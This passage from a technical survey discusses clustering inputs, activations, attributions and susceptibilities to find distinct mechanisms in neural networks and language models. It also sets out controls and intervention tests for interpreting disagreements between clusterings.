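| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture is highly faithful on both tasks, but it mostly combines the edges of the two separate circuits, with only 2% of its edges appearing in neither. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a dataset involves a single mechanism. Grouping the examples first might keep the mechanisms separate.

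The researchers then tested whether this also happens within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content. The tasks were addition, boxes, completing a repeated sequence, and identifying an indirect object, such as choosing "Mary" after a sentence in which John gives an apple to someone. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models and tested it on related variants. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the estimated noise.

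| Task | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The total mostly reflects one task, since 101 of the pairs involve boxes. Transfer in one direction may mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence for distinct mechanisms. But some of these failures were small. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, only 0.06 below the fourth object's own circuit, a difference barely larger than the noise.

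To find such differences without knowing the variants, Rai and colleagues clustered the examples by their edge attributions. Each example is a row with one column per edge, which gives about ten thousand columns for GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the three models, and about a million for Llama. They first made each row binary, assigning 1 to the fewest edges that make up 99% of the example's total absolute attribution and 0 to the rest. An example with attributions of 6, −3, 0.95 and 0.05 becomes (1, 1, 1, 0), because the first three make up 9.95 of a total of 10. This removes differences in the overall strength of a prediction. They then reduced the rows to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and applied k-means.

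When a dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. This result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one, because sums, sentences about people and repeated sequences also look different as text.

In the seven harder pairs, which had no transfer, all the indirect-object examples and 87–99% of the box examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The researchers then found a circuit for each cluster and compared it with circuits from random groups of the same sizes, because even random groups yield slightly different circuits. For four of the seven pairs, the clusters' circuits clearly explained different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary for two pairs. Among the other 129 pairs, the attribution clusters were not consistently more structured than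 random groups.

The successes also depended on giving k-means the true number of variants. Rai and colleagues did this because their automatic rule split these smaller datasets too finely, typically into ten clusters when there were two or three variants.

Clustering the text might have worked as well for the indirect objects, since most of those pairs compared names with single letters. The box prompts are more informative because all eight positions used the same template, so comparing the words alone would not easily group the prompts by position. In Llama, one cluster consisted of 74 questions about the first object, and 67 of the 82 examples in another were about the eighth. The clusters also mixed prompts that separated the list with commas and prompts that used full stops, so they did not simply follow punctuation.

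The method can also separate examples that the same circuit can handle. In all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. But in Llama, one cluster of 200 examples contained 199 of the shortest repeated sequences, evidently because their attributions differed from those of longer sequences. A cluster of attributions is therefore a hypothesis about a mechanism, as Rai and colleagues also describe it.

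The quality of the attributions matters too. Every circuit found using integrated gradients scored above 0.3 on its own variant, with a median of 0.90. Circuits found using a single gradient, which takes less compute, scored below 0.3 in 17 of 59 cases. Clustering the single-gradient attributions might group examples by errors in the estimate.

An appendix compares distances, ways of reducing the rows and clustering algorithms, but always on the same edge attributions. The random groups show that these attributions contain useful information in the clearest cases, but not that they work better than activations, which might also encode the object's position.

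### Susceptibilities and activations

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, cluster a different kind of score. A susceptibility measures how a part of the model would respond if a particular token in its context became slightly more common in the training data. For a component C,

χ_C = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

w is a setting of the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token, L is the average loss over the data, and φ_C is a measurement tied to the component. The researchers sample many settings close to the trained weights and calculate the covariance across them. The susceptibility is positive if φ_C tends to be high when the loss on this token is low compared with the average. Each row of the table holds one susceptibility per attention head.

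They computed these rows for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, an even smaller model, and linked near neighbours in a graph. They then searched for groups with low conductance, which is the total weight of the edges leaving a group divided by the total degree of its members. In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by an edge of weight 0.1, each triangle has a conductance of 0.1/6.1, or about 0.02. The search found 510 clusters, and a token did not have to belong to any of them.

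The clusters often split one token by its role. Asterisks for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks for formatting, and slashes in fractions were separate from slashes in dates and web addresses. Other clusters joined different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Grouping examples by the predicted token alone could not produce either result, but grouping them by a few neighbouring tokens might, because a multiplication sign usually has numbers or variables beside it.

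Gordon and colleagues also checked whether the same groups of tokens remained clustered in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The clusters' conductance stayed well below that of random sets of tokens, which was about 1. This makes it unlikely that the clusters are an accident of one small model. But tokens with similar contexts would probably cluster together in many models even if each model processed them differently.

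They compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder features computed from the activations of the larger Pythia-70M, not with clusters of activations, so their comparison with activations is indirect. A cluster counted as matched if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and rarely active on tokens from other clusters. By this measure, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. The others might be absent from the activations, absent from this set of features, or spread over several features, since many features can be active on one token. A match also doesn't show that the feature groups tokens the same way the cluster does. A feature that responds to every asterisk could match the cluster of multiplication signs without distinguishing them from formatting marks.

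Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work by Dalvi and colleagues (2022), who found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, and interpreted them as concepts the model had learned. Dalvi and colleagues used a different model and had a different goal, so we can't tell from their work whether the same tokens would group differently by activations than by susceptibilities.

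Clustering the activations before a token cannot separate different continuations of the same text, because those activations depend only on the context. For example, if the same text ends in a full stop, its activations are identical whether a new sentence or a line break follows. Clustering parameter gradients or susceptibilities can separate these cases, because both depend on the loss for a particular token. Clustering attributions can too, if each row explains the token that actually followed.

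## How should a disagreement between clusterings be interpreted and tested?

When attribution clusters cut across input clusters, the model may be treating similar-looking examples differently, which is usually what the researcher hopes to find. But the clusterings may also differ only because of the methods used to compute them. Checking the computation first makes sense because it requires no experiments on the model.

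### Settings, reruns and the number of clusters

A clustering depends on how the rows are scaled and reduced in dimension, the distance measure, the algorithm and the number of clusters. If these choices differed between the inputs and the attributions, that alone could explain the disagreement. In Mikołajczyk and colleagues' work on skin photographs, preprocessing mattered about as much as the type of data. A fair comparison applies the same steps to both tables, then varies one choice at a time.

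It also helps to know how stable each clustering is. One can rerun k-means on each data type from new starting positions, or on random subsets of the examples, and compute the adjusted Rand index between runs. Suppose the index between the input and attribution clusterings is 0.4. If two runs on the inputs alone reach only 0.5, the data type may have little to do with the disagreement. If repeated runs reach 0.9 for both inputs and attributions, the data type probably contributes to the disagreement.

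The number of clusters can also mislead, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* shows. The study clustered logistic regression models, rather than patients. The models were fitted to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. For each of 100 random splits of the patients into training and test sets, the study fitted 100 models that differed only in how strongly they penalised large weights. K-means grouped the 100 models in each split by each model's attributions, averaged over the same 200 patients, and the silhouette determined the number of groups.

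| Attributions | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 100 splits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 19 splits | 56 | 18 | 4 | 3 |

Both rows of the table describe the same models. For SHAP, the average silhouette was nearly the same with three, four or five groups (0.665, 0.662 and 0.651), which suggests that k-means was dividing a continuous range. This fits how the models were made, since their attributions changed gradually as the penalty weakened. LIME's silhouette peaked at two groups, but k-means placed the cut near the middle of the same gradual change. If examples vary this smoothly, two data types can disagree just because k-means cuts the range in different places.

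When the study shuffled the labels before training, the same procedure still found two groups on average, even though the models had learned nothing about tumours. A finding of more than one cluster therefore needs to be compared with a control like this one.

The study also clustered the models by their predictions. The adjusted Rand index between these groups and the attribution groups was 0.011 for LIME and 0.014 for SHAP. These values are low mostly because the predictions formed a single group in 97 of the 100 splits, not because the predictions and attributions divided the models in conflicting ways. The index is always 0 when one clustering has only one group. If the two figures are averages over all the splits, the other three splits must have averaged about 0.4 to 0.5. Models from different LIME groups gave the same answer for 99% of patients.

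Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a criterion that can help with choosing the number of clusters. They call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it increases

log(accuracy) − complexity

Adding a cluster to accommodate a few awkward examples makes the explanation more complex, so it is worthwhile only if the explanation then predicts the model's behaviour better. An explanation that is accurate on the data used to build it may also fail on new data. Testing the clusters on new data means assigning new examples to the existing groups and checking whether the model treats them as predicted.

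### Which output, and which model?

The quantity that the attributions explain can itself create groups. In another experiment, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* trained 100 neural networks that differed only in their random seed. In 79 of 100 splits, between two and seven of the networks formed a separate group when clustered by SHAP values, with about the same accuracy as the rest. Some pairs of networks had almost opposite attributions. No such group appeared with LIME.

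The SHAP values explained the network's raw score for one class, while LIME explained the probability. Adding the same amount to the raw scores of both classes leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that amount depends on the input, it changes the attributions of each raw score. The small group may therefore reflect a part of the scores that has no effect on any prediction. This part cancels out when SHAP is used to explain the difference between the two raw scores instead.

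Retraining can change the attributions as well. The same study reconstructed a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and fitted it to 20 random samples of 915 tumours. It then compared lists of the 50 most important genes, measuring overlap as the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.887 for one model explained on two separate sets of 40 patients, but only 0.108 for two models explained on the same 40 patients. Patient clusters based on one of these models' attributions might well disappear after retraining.

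Clusterings may disagree because some features are correlated, which lets models divide the credit between those features in many ways. In the study's test with artificial data, the models received two interchangeable copies of one signal. The attributions of 50 models formed five groups, which differed only in the first copy's share of the credit: 98%, 74%, 49%, 32% or 5%. Adding the two copies' attributions together before clustering would have merged these groups.

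On the gene data, replacing the 1,000 genes with 50 or 100 principal components, which are uncorrelated, left a single group in every split. According to the study, this is consistent with correlation being the cause but does not prove it, because the compression also discarded most directions in the data.

### Errors in the attributions

If the attributions describe the model badly, their clusters will too. An obvious check is to recompute the attributions with another method or baseline. A method can be good enough for ranking features and still be unsuitable for clustering. Basu found that LIME gave inferior clusters for a random forest that predicted house prices and for a classifier that distinguished handwritten 4s from 5s, although for the digits it ranked features by importance about as well as most of the other methods.

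How well each method's clusters match the inputs cannot settle which attributions are right. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) uses this match to test stability, on the principle that similar objects should have similar explanations. In its data on several types of failure, SHAP matched better than LIME for every group except "No Failure". But this test counts an attribution cluster that separates similar-looking photographs as an error, even if the cluster has exposed a real shortcut.

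Agreement between attribution methods does not settle it either. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a small network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 116 sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small. They explained the network's output with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. The methods' rankings of the features correlated at 0.42 to 0.80.

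The researchers then increased each feature inside the language model and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The correlation between the size of this change and the size of the attribution was only 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients, and 0.20 for gradient times input. The attributions did not reliably predict the direction of the change.

Part of this gap may arise because the attributions explained the small network while the interventions measured the language model. The small network may use information that the language model does not use. The same problem arises whenever someone clusters attributions computed for a separate classifier trained on a model's activations.

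For single sentences, the sizes of the SHAP values correlated at 0.35 on average with the effects of switching features off, but at only 0.08 among features that were active in the sentence. Most of the match therefore came from separating active features from inactive ones, which the activations already do. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to test whether attributions would pick out the features whose activations changed. Attributions did so fairly well when the edit added a sentiment clause (AUC 0.79), but hardly better than chance when it deleted a sentiment word (0.52). Attributions may therefore be poor at revealing a cluster defined by something its members lack.

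Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common direct tests of explanations can also conflict, ranking the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation selects and measures how far the model's score falls, so a small drop is good. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those features, so a large drop is good.

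Suppose a photograph contains a horse, a rider and a watermark, and a model gives these scores for "horse":

| What remains in the picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Horse, rider and watermark | 0.9 |
| Horse and rider | 0.9 |
| Rider and watermark | 0.6 |
| Watermark only | 0.6 |
| Horse only | 0.5 |

Keeping only the watermark lowers the score by 0.3 and keeping only the horse lowers it by 0.4, so sufficiency favours the watermark as the explanation. Removing the watermark does not lower the score and removing the horse lowers it by 0.3, so comprehensiveness favours the horse. Both results are true of the model, which can rely on the watermark when the horse is missing. Someone who only removed the watermark would conclude that it did not matter. It is therefore best to test a suspected feature by removing it where it occurs and inserting it where it does not, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did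 with the copyright tag.

Edited inputs may also be unlike any in the training data, and that alone may change the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts an intervention as valid only if training prepared the model for such inputs, which is rarely true of ordinary classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, one can at least compare the effect of the edit with that of another edit of the same size that leaves the suspected feature unchanged.

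*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method designed to make its scores add up to the output will pass a test of whether they do, so that test is uninformative for such methods.

### Measuring the disagreement

After ruling out the obvious artefacts, one can measure how much the clusterings disagree. Suppose clustering 100 input images directly gives two clusters of 50, and clustering their attributions gives clusters of 80 and 20. The table shows two ways these clusters might overlap.

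| | Even split: large attribution cluster | Even split: small attribution cluster | Nested: large attribution cluster | Nested: small attribution cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input cluster 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Input cluster 2 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Both cases have 4,950 pairs of images. The input clustering puts both images in the same cluster for 2,450 pairs and the attribution clustering does so for 3,350, so by chance they would share about 1,658 of these same-cluster pairs. With the even split, they share 1,650, and the adjusted Rand index is about −0.01. In the nested case they share 1,850, and the index is still only about 0.15.

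Yet the nested case is far from random. If the clusterings were unrelated, the chance of all 20 images falling in the same input cluster would be about one in 5.7 million. The index is low because most images are in the large attribution cluster, which spans both input clusters. One should therefore read the cross-table as well as the index, and calculate what share of each small cluster falls in each cluster of the other data type.

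In the nested case, one can cluster the inputs again with three clusters instead of two. If the 20 images now separate from the rest, the group was already present in the inputs, and the two clusterings differed only in how finely they divided the data. With the even split, the attributions divide the images by something unrelated to the main division of the inputs.

One can also compare two tables without forming clusters at all. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, did this for methods that estimate which training documents influenced a language model's output. One of their measures is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For tables X and Y with the same examples as rows, and with the mean subtracted from each column,

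CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if both tables have the same pattern of similarities between examples, and 0 if the columns of one are uncorrelated with those of the other. It avoids having to choose a number of clusters, but it still depends on the scale of the columns. In the earlier four-example network, the CKA between inputs and attributions is 0.02. Dividing the unused feature x₃ by 100 raises it to almost exactly 1.

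Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods, each based on shared words, text embeddings, the model's internal states or gradients, using seven language models and five tasks. Two methods mostly represented the documents similarly if they used the same kind of information and differently if they did not. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. When the two methods used different kinds of information, accuracy exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and methods based on embeddings.

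The pattern of agreement was stable, however. Trees that grouped the methods by their CKA correlated at 0.80 on average across models and tasks. Random noise would not produce such a regular disagreement. In the documents the researchers read, matches based on shared words often followed repeated prompt templates. Gradients tended to match documents that called for similar kinds of answers, even when they had few words in common. A stable disagreement can still come from a systematic artefact, such as the scale of a column, so stability does not show which data type describes the model better.

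### What puts an example in its cluster?

Testing a cluster with an intervention requires knowing which feature to change. Looking at a few members may suggest one feature, but the clustering algorithm may have used another. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, identify the features the algorithm used by attributing cluster membership to the input features.

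For k-means, an example x belongs to cluster c if its centre μ_c is closer than any other centre μ_k. The evidence for c over k is the difference between the squared distances, in which the squared length of x cancels:

‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k)·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, as in one layer of a neural network. A second layer takes a smoothed minimum over the competing clusters, so the closest competitor counts most. These two layers make the clustering a small neural network that needs no training, and LRP can pass the evidence back to the features.

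In the four-example network, the input clusters {A, C} and {B, D} have centres at (½, ½, 5) and (½, ½, −5). The weights 2(μ_c − μ_k) are therefore (0, 0, 20) and the constant is 0. For A, whose input is (1, 0, 5), the evidence is 20 × 5 = 100, all from x₃, the feature the model does not use.

For clusters of activations, the two extra layers go on top of the original network, and LRP runs through both down to the pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues applied this to VGG-16, clustering the activations at different positions within an image. In a street scene, clusters from the shallowest of the three layers they examined followed edges, colours and textures. In the deepest layer, one cluster covered a streetcar and another covered the traffic signs and lights. For clusters of attributions, the method shows which features' attributions separate one group from another.

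The explanations can also show that a clustering is better than its score suggests. The researchers clustered messages from 20 newsgroups, and the clusters matched the newsgroups poorly, with a purity of 45%. But two messages from different newsgroups shared a cluster because both contained "evidence" and related words such as "court" and "warrant". A cluster can therefore be meaningful even when it matches known labels poorly, though a handful of messages can't establish that the whole clustering is sound.

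A test of the method on handwritten digits replaced pixels in order of relevance and recorded how fast the evidence for cluster membership fell. The evidence fell faster with this method than with two simple gradient methods, but more slowly than with two methods that require more computation. Those two had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test.

This approach covers k-means and some extensions of it. For other algorithms, one can train a classifier to predict the cluster labels, then explain the classifier. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) includes a baseline that fits XGBoost to the labels and computes SHAP values. The SHAP values explain XGBoost's approximation of the clustering, so one should first check that XGBoost predicts the labels accurately.

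Explaining why examples were grouped together matters even when the clusters look right. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that models trained without labels often represent examples in a way that gives correct predictions for the wrong reasons. A cluster of activations may contain exactly the expected images and still depend on an irrelevant feature they share. Explaining the cluster doesn't show whether the model's prediction depends on the same feature, so an intervention test is needed to find out.

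### Which test fits which pattern?

The right test depends on which data types show the groups.

| Where the groups appear | Competing explanations | Test or control |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | The model ignores the feature, or the attributions miss it | Change the feature and record the output |
| Attributions only | The model relies on different features in each group, or the attribution method created the groups | Change each group's feature in both groups; use another attribution method |
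| Activations but not attributions | The model computes the feature without using it for this output, or the attributions miss it | Ablate the units that separate the groups; check other outputs |
| All three | The model uses the feature, uses something that goes with it, or merely passes on a pattern in the inputs | Change only that feature; repeat the clustering with a randomised model |

It is always best to choose the feature using one half of the examples and run the test on the other half, because the researcher may otherwise pick a feature that happens to fit those particular images. Random groups of the same sizes show how large a difference can arise by chance. Rai and colleagues used such groups in their language-model experiments.

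When clusters appear in the inputs but not in the attributions, changing the feature that separates them tests whether the model uses it. If the output stays the same, the model probably ignores the feature, and the attributions correctly omit it. If the output changes, the attributions omit something the model uses. Suppose a model outputs min(x, 1), and x is 0 for half the images and 3 for the other half. The outputs are 0 and 1, determined entirely by x. But gradient times input gives every image an attribution of 0, because the input is zero in one group and the gradient is zero in the other. The attributions therefore form one cluster instead of two. Shapley values with a zero baseline would be 0 and 1, so switching methods would reveal the mistake.

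If **only the attributions** separate the groups, the test should show that the model relies on a different feature in each group. Suppose the attributions suggest that a model recognises some horse photographs by the hurdles and others by the horse's outline, though all of them show both. One can test this by covering each feature in both groups and recording the average drop in the "horse" score. The numbers here are invented.

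| What is covered | Hurdle group | Outline group |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdles | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Horse's outline | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The test has to cover the outline as well as the hurdles, because the hurdle group might be more sensitive to any change. The second row rules this out, since covering the outline has a larger effect on the other group. If the drops were 0.30 and 0.15 in the first row and 0.40 and 0.20 in the second, one group would be twice as sensitive as the other to both changes, and there would be no evidence of two strategies.

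Retraining tests whether the training procedure reliably produces the two strategies. If the groups disappear in a new model but the intervention worked in the old one, the old model did have two strategies.

**Activations but not attributions.** Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with a fixed value, such as zero. In the four-example network, the activation clusters differ in h₃, but setting h₃ to zero changes no output. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 for A and B only, and setting h₂ to zero does the same for C and D only. The ablations therefore support the attribution clusters and show that the activation clusters reflect an unused unit.

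However, it is worth ablating units separately as well as together. Replacing both h₁ and h₂ with their averages, ½ and ½, leaves every output at 1, which would wrongly suggest that neither unit matters. The intervention tool can also affect the output. Rewriting activations with an autoencoder introduces errors by itself, so Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each intervention with a run in which the autoencoder rewrote the activations without any edit.

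If ablating the units does not change the chosen output, they may still affect another one. For example, the network that predicted 40 attributes of celebrity portraits could have units that affect its prediction of hair colour but not the chosen output.

Inputs, activations and attributions can all give the same groups even if the model has not learned to use the feature that separates them. Hidden layers often preserve large differences between inputs, and attributions can inherit them, as may have happened with the engine-noise recordings. One control is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the clustering. If the same groups appear, training was not needed to produce them, and the agreement between the three clusterings is weak evidence about what the model learned. The trained model may still use the feature, and testing that requires changing the feature.

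The edit should not change anything that usually appears with the feature. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues replaced the padded borders of the aeroplane photographs but kept the sky.
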